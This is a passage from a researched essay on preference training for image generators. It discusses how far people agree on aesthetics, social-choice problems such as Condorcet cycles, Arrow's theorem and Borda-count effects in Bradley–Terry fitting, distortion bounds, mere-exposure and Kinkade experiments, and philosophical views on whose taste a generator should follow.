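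The similarity may also be weaker evidence about public taste than it seems. The same two artists interpreted every poll and painted every picture, and their surveys covered much the same subjects everywhere. A "favourite" can also be the choice of a fairly small share of people. In Dia Center for the Arts' *Russian Survey Results*, 24% chose light blue, 7% dark blue and 22% green. In the center's *Web Survey Results*, blue came first with 27%. Blue won almost everywhere, but it did not get a majority in any of these three polls.

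### Agreement depends on the choice of pictures

People agree more when the pictures differ widely in quality. The review *Facial attractiveness*, drawing on Hönekopp's work, notes that individual taste matters more when the faces are similar, as in a beauty contest, or when the raters come from different backgrounds.

The figures from Vienna show how large this effect could be. For faces, the variance was 1.18 for shared taste and 0.68 for individual taste. If researchers kept only faces whose average ratings were spread half as widely, the shared variance would fall to a quarter, or about 0.29. With the variance for individual taste unchanged, its share would rise from 36% to 70%, nearly as high as for abstract paintings.

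*Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior* (Pham and Chikazoe, 2026) is a possible example. In this study, 37 Japanese participants priced artworks and ranked faces and scenes. They agreed most about men's faces, where the average correlation between two people was only 0.29. The faces came from printed publications such as commercial magazines, which presumably print few unattractive ones. Participants agreed even less about the scenes, which came from AVA's contest photographs.

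In preference training, raters compare two pictures made from the same prompt. While generators still make obvious mistakes, raters can agree on which picture is worse. As these mistakes become rarer, both pictures will more often be competent, and the choice will depend more on individual taste.

An average preference therefore describes most people's judgments of very different faces and, to a lesser extent, of natural landscapes. It describes few people's taste in art, and probably few choices between two equally polished pictures. For the prompt "a woman in a café", most people may well agree that one face is more attractive than another, but they are much less likely to agree on how the café should be furnished or which style of painting would suit the scene.

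## Can many tastes be combined into one collective choice?

When raters disagree because some made a mistake, pooling their choices works well. Suppose one of two pictures shows a hand with six fingers, and each rater independently picks the other picture 70% of the time. A majority of nine raters will then pick it about 90% of the time, and a larger group will do better. This is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet, and it assumes there is a right answer.

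If raters disagree about whether a café should look like a photograph or a painting, asking more people won't bring the result closer to a right answer, because there isn't one. Someone has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice, and different rules can pick different pictures from the same preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard preference training treats conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth, as if every disagreement were about an error such as a hand with six fingers.

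### Majorities that run in a circle

The obvious rule is to let the majority decide each pair. Condorcet found a problem with it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates with three equal groups. Here they rank three pictures:

| Group | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

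Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose two thirds of people prefer picture A to picture B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever of the three a generator shows, two thirds of people would rather have seen one particular alternative.

Someone who runs the vote as a knockout can also choose the winner, because the picture that sits out the first round always wins. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B.

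Majority preferences never form a circle if pictures differ only in brightness and each person prefers whichever picture is closer to their ideal brightness. But pictures usually differ in many ways at once, so we can't rule circles out in general.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. With three or more pictures and at least two people, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all five of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

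| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one picture to another, the group ranking puts it higher. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no one person whose preferences always settle the result. |
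| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two pictures depends only on how people rank those two. |

Majority voting fails the second condition, as the three groups show.

Averaging people's ratings meets all five conditions except, strictly speaking, independence as Arrow stated it. It always gives a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It also compares two pictures without involving a third, but the result can change even when nobody's ranking does. In the ten-person example at the start, picture A had a mean rating of 6.0 and picture B 5.8. If two of the six people who gave B a 3 had given it a 5, B's mean would have risen to 6.2, above A's, though all ten people would still have ranked the pictures exactly as before. Averaging escapes the theorem because Arrow allowed only rankings as input, and ratings contain more information.

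This escape requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings. Arrow thought this was impossible, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. One person's 10 might express no more pleasure than another person's 7. The economist Amartya Sen replied that someone judging what would be best for a society, and not just counting votes, may need such comparisons. People make them all the time, for instance when someone who doesn't much mind which picture goes on the wall gives way to someone who does. But preference training can't make them directly, because raters usually record only which picture they prefer.

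### The voting rule inside preference training

A developer who fits one score to everyone's choices is using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting scores with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks pictures by their Borda count. A picture's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another picture, averaged over all the other pictures. The proof assumes unlimited choices between randomly drawn pairs and a model that can give each picture any score.

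The ten-person example shows how this differs from average satisfaction. The table adds a fourth picture, D, a slightly duller version of A.

| Picture | Rating from four people | Rating from the other six | Mean rating | Borda count without D | Borda count with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 50% | 67% |
| B | 10 | 3 | 5.8 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 2 | 7 | 5.0 | 60% | 60% |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | – | 33% |

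Without D, the preference model scores C highest, although C has the lowest mean rating of the three. When the raters also compare D with the others, A moves into first place, because all ten people prefer A to D. Nobody has changed their mind about A or C, and six of the ten still prefer C to A. This breaks Arrow's independence condition, so the choice of pictures to compare can decide the winner.

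The same thing happens if some pictures merely appear more often than others. When raters see all three pictures in Condorcet's circle equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal. But if C appears twice as often as A or B, B gets the highest score because it beats C.

The pictures in a preference collection usually come from generators, which tend to produce many similar ones. Halpern and colleagues discuss work by Procaccia and others, who proved that near-duplicates can change Bradley–Terry scores and proposed giving less weight to pictures that have many close neighbours. This helps, but someone still has to define "close". Two portraits that differ only in the smile might be duplicates for one purpose and opposites for another.

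The Borda count also tends to favour compromises. A wins in the last column although it is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the rule can reward bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This is only a tendency, so it is a weak explanation of the AI look. Without D, the Borda winner was C, which four people strongly disliked.

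Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count replaces each person's feeling about a picture with the picture's percentile among all those compared, and then averages the percentiles. This is why strong feelings have so little effect. The four people who love B could lower their rating from 10 to 6.5 without changing its score, since B would still be their favourite. This protects the group from a few people with extreme tastes, but it also hides the difference between a mild preference and a strong one.

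Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda ranking and the mean ranking agree when people's departures from the mean are independent from picture to picture and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each. That condition fails here because everyone agrees about A but people are divided over B. It probably fails for many real collections too, since people disagree much more about abstract paintings than about faces.

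### Hidden differences between raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the preference model. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. Most users gain a little, but the students who need the grants lose a lot. If the data had included each student's income, the preference model could have learned that the two groups want different things.

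The question that raters answered can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with choices between chatbot replies, where some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained preference models on these choices and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness choices and 25% for the model trained on both. HPSv3's training data has a similar mixture, because it combines several collections whose raters had different instructions.

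Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover how options rank by mean satisfaction from anonymous choices between pairs, however many choices it has. Populations with different mean satisfaction can make exactly the same choices.

People who understand the rule can also manipulate it. With D in the comparison, the six people who prefer C could pretend to like D better than A. A's Borda count would then fall from 67% to 47%, and C would win with 60%. Raters who work for a fixed fee have little reason to do this, but people who care what a generator produces might do it.

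Developers can change the rule, sometimes without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before training. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks pictures by the number of majority votes they win. The step looks like data cleaning, but in the example it would move the top score from A to C. C beats every other picture, so it would come first with or without D. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes choosing the rule deliberately, using training formulas that correspond to different voting rules.

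### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one picture to another, it gives the preferred picture the higher score. A preference model may not, because it has to score new pictures by their features and so can't set each picture's score independently.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score a picture by a weighted sum of its features, as the LAION predictor does. It proves that Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can produce a model that scores one picture below another although every rater prefers the first. The model can also contradict the majority even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking that a weighted sum could reproduce.

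*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simple example of how this happens. In a version with pictures, everyone likes both qualities but values detail twice as much as brightness. Raters compare a plain picture, a much brighter one, and one that is very slightly dimmer than the plain picture but slightly more detailed.

| Picture | Brightness | Detail | Value to every rater | Fitted score |
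|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Detailed | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the detailed picture to the plain one, but it gets a lower score. The example limits the overall size of the weights, so more weight on detail means less on brightness. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in brightness, and predicting those correctly with confidence improves the fit more than capturing a tiny difference in detail. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between raters can have the same effect as a limit on the weights, because the fit penalizes large scores when some raters choose the other way.

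A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with limited weights. They also found that, in an idealised setting, a weighted-sum score satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the differences are all the same size. For pictures, this would mean comparing pairs that differ in detail, mood or composition as often as pairs that differ in brightness. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures, but it isn't a standard training method.

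These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often. Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous anyway. The practical lesson is probably that a preference everyone shares can get lost if the data include few comparisons that test it.

### How much satisfaction can the rule lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much satisfaction can be lost by relying on choices alone. They assume that each person would get a satisfaction between 0 and 1 from each picture and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a picture's score equal to k times that person's satisfaction from it. The higher k is, the more reliably people choose the picture they like more. If k is 5, they choose it 73% of the time when the difference in satisfaction is 0.2, and 99% when it is 1. A method's distortion is the best possible average satisfaction divided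 by the average satisfaction the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that people in that population could have been twice as satisfied on average.

Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one choice and there are many pictures, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

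which is about 2.5 when k is 5. Their proof uses a small group with strong tastes. Suppose 9% of people get satisfaction of 1 from one particular picture and none from any other. The remaining 91% get nothing from that picture and 0.04 from each of the others. With k at 5, every comparison then comes out at about 50/50. The votes give no hint of which picture is special, although its average satisfaction is 0.09 and the others' is only 0.036.

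If each person made several choices, a method could in principle find the 9%, because the same people would keep picking the same picture. This would require a record of who made each choice, which Pick-a-Pic kept but HPD v2 did not.

For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or about 6.4 when k is 5. When k is large, the distortion can reach at least about k, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum.

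The distortion can grow exponentially with k once training includes a penalty for moving away from the original generator. In the proof, nearly all the comparisons are against a popular picture that the original generator almost never makes. Two other pictures usually lose to it. A tiny minority loves the first, and most people like the second a little. The first therefore loses slightly less often and gets a higher score. The penalty prevents the generator from making the popular picture, so it switches almost entirely to the minority's favourite and leaves nearly everyone dissatisfied. If developers choose the pairs in certain lopsided ways, the distortion has no upper limit.

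Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 reply to this result, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. They show that the exponential distortion comes from a mismatch between the compared outputs and those of the original model. They analyse a version of the training that caps extreme scores. If the compared outputs come from the original model in the proportions it normally produces, distortion grows only in proportion to k, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Distortion increases with the size of the mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

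This is a reason for developers to collect choices between their own generator's pictures, as Krea seems to have done. Training a new generator on old choices between Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures is riskier. But all these bounds describe the worst possible population, and typical losses could be much smaller.

### One winner or a range of pictures

A maximal lottery, a method from voting theory, can achieve the unavoidable minimum. It shows different pictures with different probabilities, chosen so that no other mix would beat it on average in a vote. For Condorcet's circle, it shows A, B and C a third of the time each. But when one picture beats every other, the lottery shows only that picture. If 60% of people prefer cheerful pictures and 40% prefer sombre ones, it never shows a sombre one.

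So even a rule with the best possible guarantee on average satisfaction can leave out two people in five. People who share a waiting room may have to accept that, but an image generator makes a new picture for each request and often offers several at once.

The table shows how many users would see at least one picture of the kind they prefer if 60% prefer cheerful pictures and the generator has no information about individual users' preferences.

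| Cheerful share of the output | Users satisfied by one picture | Users satisfied by at least one of four | Sets of four that include a sombre picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 98.3% | 60% | 63% | 7% |
| 60% | 52% | 93% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 94% |

The second row shows the result of training with a weak penalty, which appeared earlier rounded to 98%. If users see only one picture, the generator satisfies the most users by always producing the kind the majority prefers. With four pictures, an all-cheerful generator still satisfies only 60% of users, while a varied one satisfies more than 90%. A generator that always made two of each kind would satisfy everyone.

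Matching the population's proportions is therefore not always the best policy, even for variety. An even split does slightly better with four pictures, and a planned set does better still. The main argument for proportion is fairness over time. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the same 40% of people miss out every time they don't specify a mood, although giving them a sombre picture would take nothing from anyone else.

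One way to show tastes in proportion to how many people hold them is to pick a person at random for each picture and show what that person likes best. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

However, some tastes shouldn't get a proportional share of the defaults. Some of Pick-a-Pic's users apparently wanted sexual pictures, so a strictly proportional generator would sometimes return one to a person who had asked for a woman holding a phone. That would be an unpleasant surprise for anyone who didn't want a sexual picture, and anyone who did could easily have asked for one. Proportional variety seems right for differences such as cheerful or sombre, painted or photographed, where users can quickly skip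 a picture they don't want. When a wrong guess could upset someone, it is better to wait for an explicit request.

### Who counts as "humans collectively"?

Every rule described so far needs a list of voters, which has to come from outside the mathematics. In practice, the voters are the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that a model trained on pooled choices from unrepresentative contractors follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

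Pooling counts choices rather than people, so raters who make more choices have more influence. Suppose nine people who prefer sombre pictures make ten choices each, and one person who prefers cheerful pictures makes 200. Cheerful pictures then win 69% of the choices, although 90% of the people prefer sombre ones. One of the LAION predictor's collections had a similar imbalance, with 50 people supplying most of the ratings. A developer who records who made each choice can correct the imbalance by giving each person the same total weight.

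Users have a stronger claim to be counted than hired raters, because the results affect them. If the pictures stayed private, there would be a good case for counting only users and letting each decide for themselves. But people publish generated pictures in advertisements, articles and school materials, where others see them without having asked for them.

The people depicted have a different kind of stake. When Abdel Magid and colleagues raised the scores of pictures of doctors, most of the people who weren't White came to look White. An Asian doctor may care about this without using an image generator or having an opinion on which picture is prettier. Arrow distinguished people's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which concern how society should be. Raters who click on the picture they like better report a taste. Whether doctors in pictures should look like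 the doctors in hospitals is a question of values, and none of the large public preference collections includes that question.

Protecting a small group depicted in the images requires a limit on what the majority can decide, such as a rule that preference training mustn't change the mix of people who appear as doctors. Giving the people depicted a vote wouldn't be enough, because a small group would still lose most votes.

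People who never see the product are the hardest to include, because developers have no clicks from them. They include photographers whose pictures are in the training data and people without internet access. A representative survey could reach many of them, as Komar and Melamid's pollsters reached a cross-section of Americans by telephone. It would have to ask what they want generators to show other people, rather than which of two pictures they prefer.

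## Is what people pick at a glance what they want?

Preference training treats people's choices between pictures as evidence of what they want. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, writes that most widely used AI systems rest on a similar assumption, that following people's preferences also means following their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this the "preferentist" approach and argues against it.

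A choice between two pictures could reveal at least four things:

| What the choice might reveal | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Momentary liking | Which do you like better right now? |
| Liking after repeated viewing | After a month with both on your wall, which do you like better? |
| A judgement that a work is good | Which is the better picture, whether or not you enjoy it? |
| A wish about what pictures the world should contain | Which kind of picture should there be more of? |

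The same person can give different answers to these questions. Someone comparing a picture of a sunlit cottage with one of a grey street might like the cottage more today, be tired of it in a month, think the street is better painted, and wish more pictures showed streets like their own.

A quick forced choice mainly measures which picture people like more in the moment. Raters usually see the two pictures once, so they can't report how their opinion of either would change over time. They also have little reason to think hard about a picture they will never see again. Researchers can ask raters to judge quality instead, but liking still affects the answers, as when people told to judge quality ranked attractive faces higher.

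A first impression may still be some guide to quality. Nanay's *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* contrasts the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who spent about two hours with a painting before judging it, with the critic Clement Greenberg, who was known for deciding in a split second. Nanay thinks both are extremes, and would be surprised if first impressions and considered judgements were unrelated.

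For some pictures, what people like at a glance is the right thing to measure. Most guests, for example, will look at a generated birthday invitation for a few seconds and never see it again.

### Showing students the same paintings again

People tend to like things more after seeing them several times, even if they don't remember seeing them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) studied it with 66 pairs of Impressionist works, each pair by the same artist and with similar subjects.

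Cutting and an assistant counted how often each work appeared in books in Cornell's libraries, and found 4,232 appearances in 980 books. Three groups of adults picked the more frequently reproduced work in the colour pairs 57% or 58% of the time. Children aged six to nine, who had presumably seen few of these paintings, picked it 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

People might prefer the more common paintings because better paintings appear in more books. To test this, Cutting showed a class some of the paintings at the start of 21 lectures, for two seconds each and without comment. Over the term, the students saw the rarer work in each of 51 pairs four times and the more common one once. At a later lecture, 116 students chose between the two works in each pair. They picked the more common one 48% of the time, compared with 57% in a class two years earlier that hadn't seen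 the paintings in lectures.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a fall from 57% to 48% changes the gap between two scores by 0.36, nearly the 0.405 gap that gives a picture 60% of the votes. A few extra seconds of viewing, spread over a term, can therefore change the gap about as much as a modest majority preference does.

The students chose between paintings instead of rating them, so we can't tell how much they liked either one. The two classes were also made up of different students, and all the paintings were by celebrated artists. The final test was itself a quick choice, with each pair on screen for about six seconds, so it shows that exposure changes momentary liking, but not that the students would have kept their new choices after some thought.

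Raters' choices may therefore partly reflect what they happen to have seen. They may not be aware of this, since students in the earlier class said they recognised fewer than 3% of the works. If generated pictures become common enough, raters might prefer the AI look because they are used to it, and preference training would then reinforce that look.

That last step goes beyond the evidence. Nanay points out that these experiments repeated the same paintings and didn't test whether seeing many works in one style makes people like new works in that style. Generators rarely repeat a picture exactly, so the effect on styles is what matters here. Some evidence for it comes from outside art. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting cites an experiment in which people who repeatedly saw certain Chinese characters came to like those characters more and, to a smaller extent, characters they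 hadn't seen.

### Seven weeks of Thomas Kinkade

Exposure can also make people like pictures less. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with landscapes by Thomas Kinkade and John Everett Millais. Kinkade was a hugely popular American painter of glowing, cheerful scenes, which one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Millais was a respected nineteenth-century English painter.

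According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings in class over seven weeks, with some paintings shown more often than others. They then rated all 60 on a ten-point scale. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a philosophy paper critical of the experiment, gives the average ratings, along with those of a control group that saw each painting only once.

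| Group | 48 paintings by Kinkade | 12 paintings by Millais |
|---|---|---|
| Saw each painting once | 5.80 | 5.22 |
| Saw paintings over seven weeks | 4.92 | 5.67 |

The control group preferred the Kinkades, while the students who had spent seven weeks with the paintings preferred the Millais landscapes. A preference model trained on the control group's choices would score Kinkade's paintings higher. Meskin compares Kinkade's paintings to a badly made ale, whose faults may not be obvious at the first sip but are after a few drinks. On this view, the students needed time to notice that the colours were garish and the scenes hackneyed.

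The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the table suggests. The fall for Kinkade was statistically significant, but the rise for Millais was not. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* nevertheless quotes one of the researchers as saying that people liked Millais more after exposure. The researchers also found no significant interaction, so they couldn't rule out that exposure affects good and bad art in the same way. Students in the exposed group rated the paintings they had seen five times lower than those they had seen once for both painters, though again the difference was not significant for Millais. Meskin's *Bad Art* says only that exposure to bad art "may decrease liking for it".

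Even after seven weeks, the Kinkades' average rating was only a little below the middle of the scale, so the students hadn't come to hate them. They may also have been bored, because there were four times as many Kinkades as Millais landscapes, and people can tire of a style they see too often, whether it is good or bad. Boredom would matter for image generators too, because their pictures tend to share a style.

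According to Cutting, one painter can't stand for all bad art, and the experiment needed at least two bad painters and two good ones from the same period. Choosing them is also a problem. Meskin and colleagues propose repeated viewing as a rough test of quality, where art is bad if people come to like it less. When looking for bad paintings for a follow-up, they considered the artist Armen Eloyan, but dropped him because they had come to like his work more. An experiment with paintings chosen this way can't test the theory, because the researchers have already removed the cases that might contradict it.

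The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other, since exposure could raise liking for some pictures and lower it for others. Neither used generated pictures. A direct test would have people choose between generated pictures, live with both for a month and then choose again. None of the large public preference collections seems to include such a second choice.

### Hume's good judges

The philosopher David Hume described something like the Kinkade result in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He wrote that a florid, superficial kind of beauty "pleases at first" but "soon palls upon the taste". He also believed that our thoughts are hurried when we first encounter a work, which confuses our real response to it.

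Hume accepted that taste is a matter of feeling, but thought that some people's feelings are a better guide than others'. A good judge has sound sense, notices fine details, has had practice, has compared many works, and is free of prejudice. Hume took the joint verdict of such judges to be the standard of taste. On this view, a generator should follow what experienced people conclude after looking carefully, even if most people would click on something else.

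Ma and colleagues did something similar for HPSv3 when they used professional artists' answers to decide who could become a rater. But this tested whether candidates agreed with the artists, not whether they had the qualities Hume listed.

The main objection to Hume's account is that someone has to pick the judges. When Gustave Caillebotte, who had owned half the works in Cutting's pairs, died in 1894, he left his collection to the French state. Jean-Léon Gérôme, an influential painter with plenty of practice, reportedly called the collection "filth". The state eventually took 38 works and turned down the rest, partly for lack of space. Hume could reply that Gérôme was prejudiced, but that would have been much harder to establish before the Impressionists became famous.

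Prejudice is also hard to remove. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes an experiment in which tasters called the same wine complex and balanced when they thought it was a great wine, but simple and faulty when they thought it was a table wine. Judges can also influence one another. In an online experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, more than 14,000 people chose songs to download. Some could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs, as measured by people who chose independently, rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. A joint verdict is therefore much better evidence when the judges don't know what the others think.

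Hume's own answer was that great works keep pleasing people across centuries and countries. If so, we could recognise good judges by their liking for such works. Cutting's experiments weaken this test of time, because famous paintings are reproduced more often, and people like a painting more when they see it more often. Cutting says exposure is one of several things that keep a painting famous, and he doesn't rule out quality, which he says he doesn't know how to measure.

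Hume also accepted that good judges can disagree. He thought a person might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. So even a perfect panel might not agree on whether a picture of a café should look like a photograph or a painting.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to consider what everyone would want under ideal conditions, instead of picking a few judges. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes this as the long-standing proposal for defining human values.

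Extrapolating someone's wishes means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would get him what he wants, though it would override his choice. The AI Yudkowsky proposed would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act only where those wishes agree. It wouldn't simply go by the majority, because he thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

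Some choices between pictures resemble Fred's, such as picking a portrait without noticing that one hand has six fingers. But a person who prefers photographs to paintings usually isn't missing a fact.

If knowing more includes seeing more pictures, what people would like also depends on which pictures they see, and perhaps in what order. Cutting's students' preferences shifted towards the rarer paintings because he showed them those most often. Another lecturer could have shown them the more common ones more often and probably shifted their preferences the other way. Both classes would have known more about Impressionism, so "what they would like if they had seen more" has no single answer. Yudkowsky also imagined people growing up further together, which might bring them closer, but someone would still have to specify what they saw.

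The main objection is that people's extrapolated wishes may conflict. Experience can make people's tastes differ more, as the research on twins' taste in faces suggests. Yudkowsky sensibly proposes doing nothing where wishes conflict. For pictures, people might agree that hands should have five fingers unless the user wants otherwise, and that a request for a dark kitchen should produce a dark kitchen. Most defaults would remain undecided, but a generator asked for a café would still have to choose what to put in it.

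### When a score replaces what it measured

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about what he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version takes over their decisions. For example, a person might start counting steps to become healthier and end up caring mostly about the count. Guo and colleagues give school grades and social media likes as other examples. They also apply the idea to pictures, and say that reducing beauty to one reward score is a classic case.

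Value capture describes developers better than generators, because a generator had no richer idea of beauty to lose. A team might start out wanting varied, surprising pictures, adopt a preference score because scores are easy to compare, and then choose whichever version scores highest. That team would choose Tang and colleagues' distilled model, even though its pictures are less varied.

Guo and colleagues suggest that users adapt to the taste built into a generator, which they call "reversed alignment". *The Message Hidden Within the Pattern* describes a similar loop, in which people adopt the simplified values that machines can measure. Such adaptation seems plausible, and exposure might be one cause, but neither Cutting's nor Meskin's experiment shows it happening with generators.

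A developer can't look through millions of pictures, but can use a score to find out that a new version draws worse hands. Relying on the score becomes risky when nobody checks whether higher-scoring pictures are still the ones the developer wanted.

### Should a generator share our taste?

Helliwell (2024) goes further in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, arguing that we don't want AI to be fully aligned with human aesthetic values. She supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls moderate value alignment, in which AI shares some but not necessarily all human values.

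Helliwell gives two reasons for her view in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Alice Helliwell*. First, people's current taste can be mistaken. Most of Van Gogh's contemporaries didn't appreciate his paintings, and Helliwell says an AI that only gave us what we think we want would deprive us of discoveries like his. Second, AI might create kinds of aesthetic value that we don't yet recognise. Her example is the weirdness of early generated pictures, with their misplaced features and extra fingers, which some artists found interesting because a human wouldn't have made those mistakes.

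The van Gogh example shows that popular taste can miss something valuable, but not that departing from it usually produces anything good, since most painters who were unpopular in the 1880s are still unpopular. Helliwell herself describes a misaligned AI that nobody would want, one that doesn't get bored as easily as we do and keeps making nearly the same picture. Generators that have lost variety in training already have a mild version of this fault.

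Her argument also depends on which of the four things we mean by taste. A generator that departs from what people like in the moment might still give them pictures that they come to love or would judge to be good. It would then be misaligned with their clicks but not with their considered values. Her stronger claim is that even our considered values may be incomplete, which no survey we could run today would let us check.

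### Is it paternalistic to look past people's choices?

All these proposals set aside some of what people choose, so a critic could call them paternalistic. If millions of people like bright, cheerful pictures, a philosopher or a developer has no obvious right to tell them they really want something else. The Kinkade experiment is a weak justification for doing so, since the students who saw his paintings a single time liked them, and the researchers had decided beforehand that the paintings were bad.

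Course notes from Stanford University give two examples of paternalism, in which a person's wiser self decides for their less wise one, and parents decide for their children. The two raise quite different concerns. People still decide for themselves if a developer asks them again after a month and trains on their second answers, but other people decide for them if the developer uses a panel of critics' answers instead. Hume's standard is therefore more open to the charge of paternalism than a delayed survey. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to resemble the wiser self deciding, but nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so in practice it would come down to a developer's guess about what people would want.

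Value capture is less open to the charge of paternalism, because Nguyen's concern is that people hand over control of their own values. The remedy is to give that control back, for instance by letting users describe what they want in their own words and making sure the generator follows the description. Dismissing someone's sincere liking for glossy pictures as a symptom of capture would still be paternalistic.

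The critic also mistakes a rater's choice between two pictures for a decision about what generators should do. When a rater prefers a cottage to a street, the developers decide whether to train on that click and make other people's pictures look more like the cottage. They therefore don't override the rater if they give the click less weight.

Helliwell's case for misalignment is strongest when the prompt leaves something open and the generator offers several pictures, since one of them can be strange with little loss to the user. The argument doesn't justify giving a grey street to someone who asked for a cheerful cottage, even if the street might improve their taste.

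## What can be trained instead of one shared taste?

Instead of pooling everyone's choices, a developer can train the generator to match the developer's own taste, produce whatever each user asks for, follow a separate model of each user's taste, or reflect the spread of tastes in a population.

### One team's taste

Krea tuned FLUX.1 Krea, released in July 2025, to its own team's taste. The company's engineers think that mixing tastes, such as those of a fashion photography fan and a minimalist drawing fan, satisfies nobody. They say a generator that has only been pretrained can make many kinds of pictures but doesn't reliably make good ones. They therefore welcomed some loss of variety, as long as the model kept making the kinds of pictures they considered ideal. They needed to start with a model that nobody had already tuned to a different taste. Most open models had been tuned too much,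 so Black Forest Labs, the company that makes Flux, supplied a raw version of its own model.

In the ten-person example at the start, this is like choosing picture B, which four people rate 10 and the other six rate 3. B would be a poor choice for a shared waiting room, but a generator that makes pictures like B could still be a good product if the six can easily use another one.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and reports that people liked its pictures more than those of earlier open models, and about as much as those of the company's closed FLUX1.1 pro. If so, a model trained on a small team's taste can do well in a general vote. That doesn't establish Krea's point about mixing tastes, because the raw model may account for much of the result. A direct test would train the same raw model on a wide group's choices and compare it with Krea's version.

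Black Forest Labs also promises "diverse, visually interesting images" in the announcement, which seems to conflict with deliberate narrowing. Both could be true if the tuning mostly removed bad pictures, or if "diverse" means different from what other generators make. The company gives no measure of variety that would settle the question.

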